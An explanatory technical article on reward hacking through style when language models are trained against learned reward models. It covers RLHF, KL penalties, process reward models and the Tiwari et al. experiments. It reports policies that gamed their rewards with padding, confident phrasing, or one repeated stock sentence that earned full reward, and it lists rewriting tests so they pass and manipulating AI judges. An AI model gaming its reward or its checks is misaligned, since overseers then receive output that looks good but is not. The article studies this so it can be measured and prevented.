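# Reward hacking through style under learned rewards, and the process-based and multiplicative reward terms meant to prevent it

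## Learned rewards, policy training and stylistic artifacts

A large language model first learns to predict text, then learns from written demonstrations to follow instructions. After that, many developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible response a probability. For many qualities developers care about, such as helpfulness or sound reasoning, nobody can write a program that computes the reward, so developers train a second model to predict human judgements and use its predictions as the reward.

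Such a learned reward is a proxy for answer quality, so a policy can raise it either by answering better or by changing the length, layout, stock phrases or tone of its answers while the reasoning stays the same or gets worse. The latter is reward hacking through style. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 43% of the reward gain in its training runs to style. One proposed remedy is to score the reasoning itself and combine that score with a reward for the correct answer, by adding the two, multiplying them, or counting the reasoning score only when the answer is right. Whether this can work depends a good deal on how the scores are produced and how training uses them.

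### Scores learned from comparisons

People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, therefore starts from pairs: annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to turn such choices into a score. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their qualities:

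P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. To fit the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

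The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and the score has no natural zero. This is harmless when an algorithm only compares responses, but it complicates multiplying the score by another reward.

The other property is that a choice doesn't record the annotator's reason for it. Liu, Shi and Sun use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model gives only the name Jacob Zuma, who had left office. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, mentions that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is correct, but also longer, more cautious and more courteous. The label doesn't show which of these differences led to the preference. To find out, one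 would need many other pairs in which the correct answer is not also the longer, more cautious and more courteous one.

### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers could simply push the policy towards whatever scores highest. They rarely do, because the reward model is imperfect and a policy that drifts far from its starting point may find the imperfections. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

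maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each response the policy writes has one probability under the policy and another under the reference, and the divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. It is zero when the two models are identical. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to write a certain response, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty for that response is 0.23 points. The change is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.23 points of reward.

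The penalty limits how far the policy shifts, regardless of direction, so it penalises a shift towards better algebra as much as an equally large shift towards confident phrasing. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) therefore describes it as helpful against reward hacking but insufficient by itself.

### Verifiers, outcome rewards and process rewards

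Some tasks need no learned reward model because a program can check the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code against tests. Such a program is called a verifier, and it typically gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that verifiers avoid the cost and noise of human evaluation but work only where a reference answer or specification exists. They also note that many researchers call learned reward models "verifiers". The distinction matters because a program that compares final answers gives no credit for style, whereas a learned reward model takes the whole text as input and may respond to anything in it.

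Rewards can also be divided into outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer, and process rewards, which depend on the quality of the reasoning that leads to it. The case for process rewards is that a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, such as a lucky guess or two errors that cancel, and an outcome reward then reinforces the faulty reasoning as well as the answer.

In practice, the distinction between outcome and process rewards partly overlaps with the distinction between verifiers and learned models. An outcome reward can come from either a verifier or a learned model. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict from the complete solution whether the final answer was correct. Its score could depend on every word of the solution, even though its training labels depended only on the answer. Process rewards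 for reasoning in ordinary language nearly always come from learned models, because few programs can judge whether a sentence of argument follows from the one before.

### From step scores to one number

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and a solution divided into steps, and scores each step in light of the steps before it. The meaning of the score depends on the training labels. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released the labels as PRM800K, which has 800,000 labels on about 75,000 solutions. A PRM trained on such labels estimates whether a step is correct.

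The cheaper method uses no human markers. A language model writes many continuations from a given step, and the step's label is the share of them that reach the right answer. A PRM trained on these labels estimates the chance of eventual success rather than the correctness of the step. Liu, Xu and colleagues observe that a logically correct step does not necessarily improve the odds of reaching the right answer.

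Training or ranking whole solutions usually requires a single number, so the step scores must be combined. Suppose a process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a four-step solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the third step is wrong. The policy then appends two harmless steps that restate earlier results and score 0.95 each. These steps are padding, which is material that adds nothing to the answer but that the scorer doesn't penalize.

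| Rule | Four steps | With two padding steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Sum | 2.90 | 4.80 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The sum of the step scores responds most strongly to the number of steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Summation* that the range of a sum grows with the number of steps, while the minimum stays within the range of a single step score. A sum also lets a few easy, high-scoring steps make up for a bad one, which the minimum prevents because the worst step determines the value of the whole solution.

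Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. They mention that the product slightly disfavours solutions with more steps, an effect visible in the table. Leaving out a step can never lower the minimum if the other scores stay the same, so under that measure a solution that attempts very little may look flawless.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains why the rule also has to fit the labels. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest makes sense if each score is the probability that one particular step is correct. But if each score estimates the chance of eventual success, the last one already takes the entire solution into account, and multiplying it by earlier estimates would count the same evidence repeatedly. Tiwari and colleagues follow this logic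 for the two families of PRM they study, using the last score for the one that predicts success and the minimum for the one that locates the first error.

### How a reward becomes an update

Much recent work on reasoning uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train an additional model to estimate how much reward a prompt should normally yield. GRPO drops that model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

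advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future, a negative one less likely. Take four attempts at a problem, of which a verifier accepts only the first, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. (These figures divide the squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, as some software does, gives 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, and includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.)

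If all four attempts are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. This is called saturation, and the group provides no training signal about which attempt was better.

The division also removes the scale of the reward. If a learned scorer gives four responses 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58, apart from the effect of the small constant, just as if one response had been right and the rest wrong. An extra 0.01 for a tidy heading can therefore drive as large an update as a correct answer does, as long as nothing else separates the responses' scores.

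When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or word fragment), so an opening pleasantry is reinforced or discouraged as strongly as the decisive line of algebra. When a PRM scores the steps, the paper instead normalises all step scores in the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from that point to the end. This is finer-grained, but summing again makes the advantage sensitive to the number of steps.

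### Reward hacking

The proxy reward is the reward used in training, and the true reward is the quality it is meant to stand for. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

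Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally important to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. The proxy is therefore hackable with respect to what the owner wants. An incomplete proxy is not always hackable, however. If it counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner.

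Papers differ on how bad the outcome must be to count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of the starting policy. Tiwari and colleagues apply it more loosely, to cases where the proxy rises while accuracy merely stagnates. The looser sense is more useful for questions of style, because a model that learns to decorate its answers may well reason no better or worse than before. Reward hacking here therefore means that the proxy reward rises while the true reward stagnates or falls.

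### What makes a feature of style an artifact

One can test whether a score depends on style by rewriting a response without changing its content and scoring it again. Tiwari and colleagues make this a criterion of robustness for PRMs, whose scores should stay roughly the same when a solution is rephrased or its wordiness changes. A surface feature that raises the score under such a rewrite, without improving the content, is a stylistic artifact. Keeping the content fixed is difficult. Adding a heading is unlikely to change the content, but a rewrite that "explains more fully" may supply a missing step, in which case the response deserves a higher score.

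Some sensitivity to style is appropriate, because readers care about style. Liu, Shi and Sun name tone and politeness among the properties that are hard to teach with a single correct example, which is part of the reason for collecting preferences, and they count fluency and compliance with a format as part of the style that demonstrations should teach. Whether a reward's sensitivity to style is an artifact depends on what the reward is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure the soundness of a proof, any change in the reward caused purely by style is an artifact. If it is supposed to measure a reader's overall satisfaction, a clear layout deserves some reward, and only the excess over its real worth to the reader is an artifact. Reasonable people will judge that worth differently.

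An invented example may help. A shop raises a price of 80 euros by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. What is the final price? One solution is plain and correct:

> 80 × 1.25 = 100. 100 × 0.75 = 75. The final price is 75 euros.

Another is fluent and wrong:

> Let's work through this carefully. Step 1: The price starts at 80 euros, rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. Step 2: These two changes are equal in size and opposite in direction. Step 3: Equal and opposite changes cancel out, so the net change is 0%. Step 4: As a check, 25 − 25 = 0, which confirms the result. Therefore, the final price is 80 euros.

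A verifier gives the first solution 1 and the second 0. A learned scorer has a harder task because the second solution's only error is in step 3, which cancels percentages that apply to different amounts. The first two steps are true, the arithmetic in step 4 is correct, and the conclusion follows from the steps before it. Real models produce solutions like this. Lightman and colleagues show one for a simple problem about a class average. It correctly sets up a sum of test scores, then invokes the distributive property to "simplify" it into a different sum, and continues smoothly to 83.33, when the correct answer is 84. Their PRM caught the error.

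The two price solutions differ in content as well as style, so isolating the effect of style requires two more versions. One is the correct solution with the numbered steps, the reassuring opening and a check added. The other is the wrong solution cut down to "the changes cancel, so the price is 80 euros". Suppose the fuller style adds 0.2 to the score of each solution. The fluent wrong solution then beats the plain correct one whenever the scorer deducts less than 0.2 for the false step.

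## The theory of why optimisation favours style

The price example treated the score as a sum, in which the fuller style added 0.2 whatever the content. Much of the theory makes the same split:

learned reward = k × content quality + style term

The factor k measures how strongly the score responds to real differences in quality. A worse response scores higher whenever its style advantage exceeds k times its quality deficit, so if k is small, even a small style term can determine which response scores higher.

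### Where the style term comes from

One source is the annotators, who have limited time. Fluency, length, format and confidence take seconds to notice, while an error deep in an argument may take minutes to find. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of each choice, which are the logarithm of the ratio between a response's chance of winning and its chance of losing. The log-odds equal an attention factor times the true difference in quality, plus a default preference, for instance for a familiar format. If attention is the same for every pair and the default is a fixed bonus for each response, the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices perfectly. The fitted reward is then exactly the sum above, so the quality of the fit doesn't reveal the problem.

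Suppose one response is 2 points better, but the other has a style worth 1 point. Careful annotators (k = 1) choose the better response 73% of the time, while hurried ones (k = 0.3) choose it only 40% of the time. A developer who sees that 60% preferred the other response cannot tell whether the annotators missed a flaw or that response was slightly better, and collecting more labels only makes the 60% estimate more precise. Xing proves more generally that comparisons alone cannot separate quality, attention and default preferences.

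Uneven attention can also make a Bradley–Terry fit rank items in the wrong order, even when the majority picks the better item in every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, but annotators notice the difference between B and C ten times as readily as the difference between A and C. The fit ranks B above A because B's wide margin over C raises its score.

The reward can also acquire a style term when annotators judge only content, because good responses in the training data tend to be longer, tidier and more assured than bad ones. Liu, Shi and Sun show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses being compared. The regression gives weight to any feature that helps predict the annotator's choice, even if that feature didn't cause the choice.

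A reward model can give more weight to a feature that accompanies correctness, such as length, than to its own estimate of correctness. In a hypothetical dataset, annotators always choose the correct response, which is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that recognised correctness perfectly would gain nothing from using length. But if it identifies the correct response only 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of length, the best weights are the log-odds of each clue, which are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for looking correct and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for being longer. When the clues conflict, the model scores the longer response higher, and in the training data that response is correct in 63% of such pairs. But a policy can lengthen its answers without correcting them. Length then stops predicting correctness, but the reward model still gives it a weight of 1.39.

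The harder it is for a reward model to detect good content, the more its score depends on features that tend to accompany good content. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, where checking an answer takes symbolic verification. A Bradley–Terry reward model struggles to learn this, so it relies on how detailed the solution looks. Because the model is fitted to minimise error over the whole dataset, a feature that many preferred responses share, such as a polite tone, can also gain weight on prompts where it is irrelevant.

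Researchers can estimate a similar split from human votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French chatbot arena Compar:IA, fits a Bradley–Terry model with a strength for each chatbot and terms for differences in presentation. The strengths control for stable differences between chatbots, but the model doesn't fully isolate the effect of style, since a chatbot's better answers may also be its longer ones.

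### The proxy compression hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, gives a more general account. People care about many properties of a response, including truthfulness, tone and safety, but an evaluator compresses them into one number. Very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can therefore receive the same score.

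The proxy compression hypothesis attributes reward hacking to this loss of information together with two other forces. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the evaluator overrates. Co-adaptation occurs when policy and evaluator change in response to each other during training and settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them. The survey calls the easily measured traits that remain after compression "survivor features", and counts verbosity and deferential formatting among them. It distinguishes four levels of exploitation:

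| Level | What the policy exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that accompany high scores | Padding, politeness, formatting |
| Representation | Different reasoning that earns the same score | A fabricated derivation with a correct answer |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the scorer | Text that manipulates a language model acting as judge |
| Environment | Tests, tools and logs | Rewriting a software test so that it passes |

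Style belongs mostly to the feature level. But the fluent, incorrect solution to the price problem comes close to the representation level, because it imitates a derivation as well as using polished language.

The hypothesis organises the cases well, but compression alone does not explain why style should grow. If a proof and a fabrication receive the same score, the score does not push the model towards either. Wang and colleagues answer that the fabrication is easier to produce, and the mathematics of the KL penalty gives "easier" a more exact meaning.

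### The optimum under a KL penalty

The objective from the previous section, average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference, has an exact solution:

final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each response's probability is its right-hand side divided by the total over all responses. Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25. A smaller β therefore means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

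In this example, a policy writes plain, stylish and substantive responses. The plain and stylish responses have the same content, and the substantive ones have better content. The last column gives the part of the increase in average proxy reward that comes from stylish responses.

| | Plain | Stylish | Substantive | Gain due to style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Start | 79% | 20% | 1% | |
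| β = 1 | 56% | 39% | 5% | 69% |
| β = 0.5 | 28% | 53% | 19% | 47% |
| β = 0.25 | 2% | 26% | 72% | 4% |

Style rises first because stylish responses are more common at the start. If a kind of response has starting probability p, always producing it adds −ln p to the divergence, which is 1.6 for the stylish kind and 4.6 for the substantive kind. Substance earns one more point of reward than style but adds 3.0 more divergence, so it overtakes style only when the penalty weight β falls below about 0.33. A cautious developer who sets a stronger penalty therefore gets mainly style from this reward.

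The share of a gain that comes from style can therefore vary for the same reward model. Tiwari and colleagues report a share of about 43% for their training runs, but more or less optimisation against the same reward might well have changed it.

The good outcome at β = 0.25 depends on substance scoring higher than any amount of style, but stylistic devices can be combined. Suppose that a fifth of the stylish responses, 4% of the total, have both a confident opening and a closing "check" and so score 2, the same as substance. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that responses with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other at every β. Responses with both devices therefore remain four times as common as substance however weak the penalty. At β = 0.25 they account for 75% of responses and substance for 19%. If a third device raised their score to 3,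 substance's share would fall to zero as β approached zero.

A response can have both qualities. If style and content vary independently at the start and their rewards add up, the formula splits into one factor for each, and style spreads as much as it would if content earned no reward. A stylistic device worth one point that appears in 20% of responses at the start appears in 40% at β = 1 and in 93% at β = 0.25. This case seems closer to ordinary practice, and it is milder because the true reward can also rise, though by less than the proxy reward.

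Actual training takes many small steps and may never reach the optimum. Li and colleagues show that when responses earn equal reward, ordinary gradient steps favour whichever is already more common, an effect that fades as more of the policy's responses earn the reward. "Cheaper" in the compression hypothesis can therefore mean "more likely to begin with". A fabrication that earns the same reward as a proof can become more likely relative to it if the starting policy produces fabrications more often.

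Training on one prompt also affects the others, because they all share the same model parameters. Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems had the same wrong answer while holding the number of errors constant. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted responses. With GRPO, that figure fell by about 10 percentage points when every problem had its own wrong answer and rose by about 66 points when all 64 had the same one. In a separate comparison where each problem had its own copy of the model, the result no longer depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer.

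A confident tone that earns credit on nearly every prompt resembles the shared wrong answer, so training should amplify it. This prediction extrapolates from two-digit answers to prose, and Li and colleagues have not tested their explanation on a full-sized language model.

### Why a token-level KL penalty restrains style poorly

Training software usually computes the KL penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common estimate, which at each token is β times the difference between the policy's log-probability and the reference's. The total penalty therefore depends on how many tokens have become more probable and by how much.

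Many stylistic changes depart from the reference at only a few tokens. Suppose the reference opens 20% of its answers with "Let's work through this carefully". Using the phrase in every answer adds about 1.6 to the divergence at the word "Let's" and almost nothing afterwards, because the reference would usually have finished the phrase in the same way. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.16 points, less than the 0.2 points that the fuller style earned in the price example. Padding adds little divergence for the same reason. If the reference would have stopped at the end of a paragraph half the time, always carrying on adds 0.69 to the divergence, a penalty of 0.07 points. A new line of reasoning may depart from the reference at dozens of tokens and add to the penalty at each.

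Two papers that are not about style derive related results. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates stretches of reasoning, typically 100 to 500 tokens long, from one-token decisions to try again or stop, and finds that the penalty on a stretch is about a hundred times the penalty on a decision. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers a policy that earns reward by agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The adjustment with the smallest penalty is to change the few answer tokens and leave the reasoning alone. Both arguments depend on token counts, so they apply equally well to a heading or a stock opening. They apply less well to a formal tone that alters word choice throughout, because the penalty accumulates.

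The token count is somewhat arbitrary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the same content can incur different total penalties depending on how the software divides it into tokens, and that rare words often incur larger penalties because they split into more tokens.

The penalty is much better at preventing gibberish. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and no gain in utility by occasionally producing a hugely overrated response. If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough raises utility to any desired level.

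The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. A search for token strings that one of them overrated found strings so improbable that using them in 1% of responses would add more than 13 units of divergence but raise the reward by only a few hundredths of a point. Style is a different kind of error because its bonus is modest and the reference model already writes stylish text often. The independence assumption also fails if the reward model learned to credit length because length accompanied quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that independence does not hold in practice.

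Penalising distance from the reference more strongly does not reliably prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward hacking was similar at all four penalty strengths tested. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose penalising steep gradients instead. They reason that if the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses, a proxy reward that jumps between them must be wrong somewhere. They acknowledge that their proof does not cover regions where the proxy is wrong but flat. A proxy that gives a mild bonus for length on every prompt could be wrong in this way.

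### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

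The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Best-of-n sampling writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. In the formula, the constant a describes the early gain in gold score and b the later decline. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

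According to Gao and colleagues, if the proxy is content quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, optimisation raises each in proportion to its variance. A style term with a third of the variance of content would then account for a quarter of the gain at every stage. The gold score would fall short of the proxy score but never decline. They attribute the decline in the curves mainly to policies leaving the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better within that range, so the proxy keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

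*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, so removing the reward model does not remove overoptimisation. It also found that small models, and models with a small KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. This agrees with the three-response example, where weak optimisation mainly added style.

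Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a simple law for the effect of the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Beyond a budget of about log M, further optimisation adds nothing that the data can support and risks making the policy worse. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy model, √log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gold scores, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

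Even this slow improvement assumes that the labels reflect true quality apart from random noise. Under Xing's model, annotators who favour a familiar format will still favour it in the next 100,000 comparisons. The gold-model experiments cannot detect this error because the 2022 gold model was itself trained on human choices, so any bias towards length it learned counted as quality in the results. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between labels and what people actually want.

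### The unknown size of the style term

All of these models take the style term as given and can predict how it will spread once its size is known, but its size and sign vary a good deal between real reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five reward models chose between correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, before and after the correct solutions were lengthened from an average of 171 words to 477. An older model did no better than chance at the original length, but chose the correct solution much more often when it was long. Several newer models did worse on the long versions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and may have overcorrected.

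The results for confidence were more consistent across models. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an admission of uncertainty. Adding such an admission to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

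## Experiments that measure how much of a reward gain is style

Rewording a trained policy's responses and scoring them again shows how much of their reward comes from style. Tiwari and colleagues did this for process reward models (PRMs) in March 2026, and one of these tests produced their 43% figure. They also tested PRMs on ordinary written solutions, and those results at first seem to contradict that figure.

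### Rewording and corrupting fixed texts

The tests on ordinary solutions use PRM-BiasBench, which Tiwari and colleagues built from ProcessBench, a set of solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the errors. GPT-4o edited the solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four kinds of edit change only the presentation and should leave the score unchanged, while the other four break the logic or the link between question and solution and should lower it. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers inspected pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

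Two PRMs with 7 billion parameters each scored the texts. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, while the Qwen PRM looks for the first wrong step. The average changes in score were:

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
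| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Nearly all the stylistic edits moved the score by less than 0.1. Breaking the logic had a much less consistent effect, and many corrupted solutions kept roughly the same score. For unrelated questions, the paper's text describes large drops for Skywork and hardly any for Qwen, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

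Some of the apparent misses may not be real misses. ProcessBench includes solutions that were already wrong, and a score near zero cannot fall much. In the paper's example of an unfounded assumption, the solution to a remainder problem has an added claim that two numbers are greater than 20, which is unjustified but does not necessarily affect the answer.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked far better against a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters than against either of the larger models.

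### Training a policy on the scores

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students. The PRM's score was the only reward. Under the smaller Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

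To find out what had raised the score, they let the policy solve problems from the 2025 competition, reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored both versions:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the score to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43%, of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining 0.226 the content component. The gain on the training problems was much larger, about 0.7, so the 43% describes only the improvement that carried over to new problems.

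The Qwen PRM failed in another way. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM scores a solution by its worst step, and the sentence contains no mistake, so it receives full reward without attempting the problem. Once every response in a group is the same sentence, the reward no longer changes the policy.

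*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar collapse with another PRM, which was trained with supervision. The policy learned to write empty or nonsensical responses, which the PRM scored highly. With a PRM trained without supervision, reward hacking began much later and the responses were longer. Neither collapse counts as style under the rewording test, because the responses contain no reasoning to reword.

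### How a scorer can ignore rewording and still reward style

Rewording fixed texts hardly affected the Skywork PRM's scores, but rewording after training removed 0.169 points. One likely reason is that GPT-4o's edits were not made to raise the score, whereas training selects for whatever raises it.

Randomly rewording ordinary solutions can understate how much reward a policy can gain through style. Suppose a scorer adds 0.016 points for each of 20 stylistic features, and an ordinary solution has about half of them. If rewording reshuffles all 20 features at random, the average change in score is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.05, so about 95% of rewordings move the score by less than 0.1. But a policy that learns to include all 20 features gains 0.16 points, and randomly rewording its solutions removes that gain on average.

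The example is invented, but its numbers are close to the measured ones. Rephrasing fixed texts changed the larger Skywork PRM's scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, and rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered them by 0.169. Many small preferences could therefore produce both results, though nobody has shown that they did.

GRPO makes such preferences easier to find, because even a difference of 0.016 can produce a full-sized update if nothing else separates the responses. On AIME problems, almost all the solutions from a policy this small are wrong, so the update depends on how the wrong solutions differ from one another, and style may be a large part of that. On easier problems, where some attempts succeed, the PRM would have more real differences to reward.

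The difference in model size may also explain part of the contradiction. The tests on fixed texts used the Skywork PRM with 7 billion parameters, while the training run used the one with 1.5 billion, which may be more sensitive to style.

### How much weight the 43% can bear

The rewording test compares reworded solutions from the trained policy with original solutions from the untrained one. This is a problem if rewording also changes the score of text that no policy has optimised.

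In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how large the resulting error can be. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors. Comparing only those two scores would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter had no effect.

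Their remedy is to compare the rewritten text with a rewrite of the rewrite, so both have passed through the same editor. If the editor's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward adds to the other effects, the errors cancel on average. In the tests with typos, the double rewrite correctly gave an effect near zero, while the single rewrite's error grew with the number of typos.

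For the PRM test, a simpler control would be to reword the untrained policy's solutions too. Tiwari and colleagues report no such comparison, so one can only calculate how much it might matter:

| Effect of rewording on the untrained policy's score | Share of the gain due to style |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 30% |
| −0.02 | 38% |
| None | 43% |
| +0.05 | 55% |

The second row uses the average change on fixed texts for the larger Skywork PRM. The last row is possible if GPT-4o writes more cleanly than a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which seems likely enough. Style accounts for a substantial part of the gain in every row, but the exact percentage varies.

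The content component should be interpreted more cautiously than the style component because it includes everything the rewording left in place, even bad reasoning. The fluent wrong solution to the price problem, for example, would still have four steps, a false cancellation and a spurious check after rewording. Tiwari and colleagues describe the policy trained on the Skywork PRM as writing elaborate but flawed reasoning, and accuracy on the training problems hardly changed. Nearly the whole gain may therefore be reward hacking as defined here, and rewording removed 43% of it.

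Some of the reasoning may also have improved. AIME answers are scored only as right or wrong, and a weak policy could learn to set up problems better without finishing any of them. Marking the first error in each solution by hand, or repeating the run on easier problems, would help distinguish better partial work from wrong reasoning that only sounds more convincing.

### Shares measured in other settings

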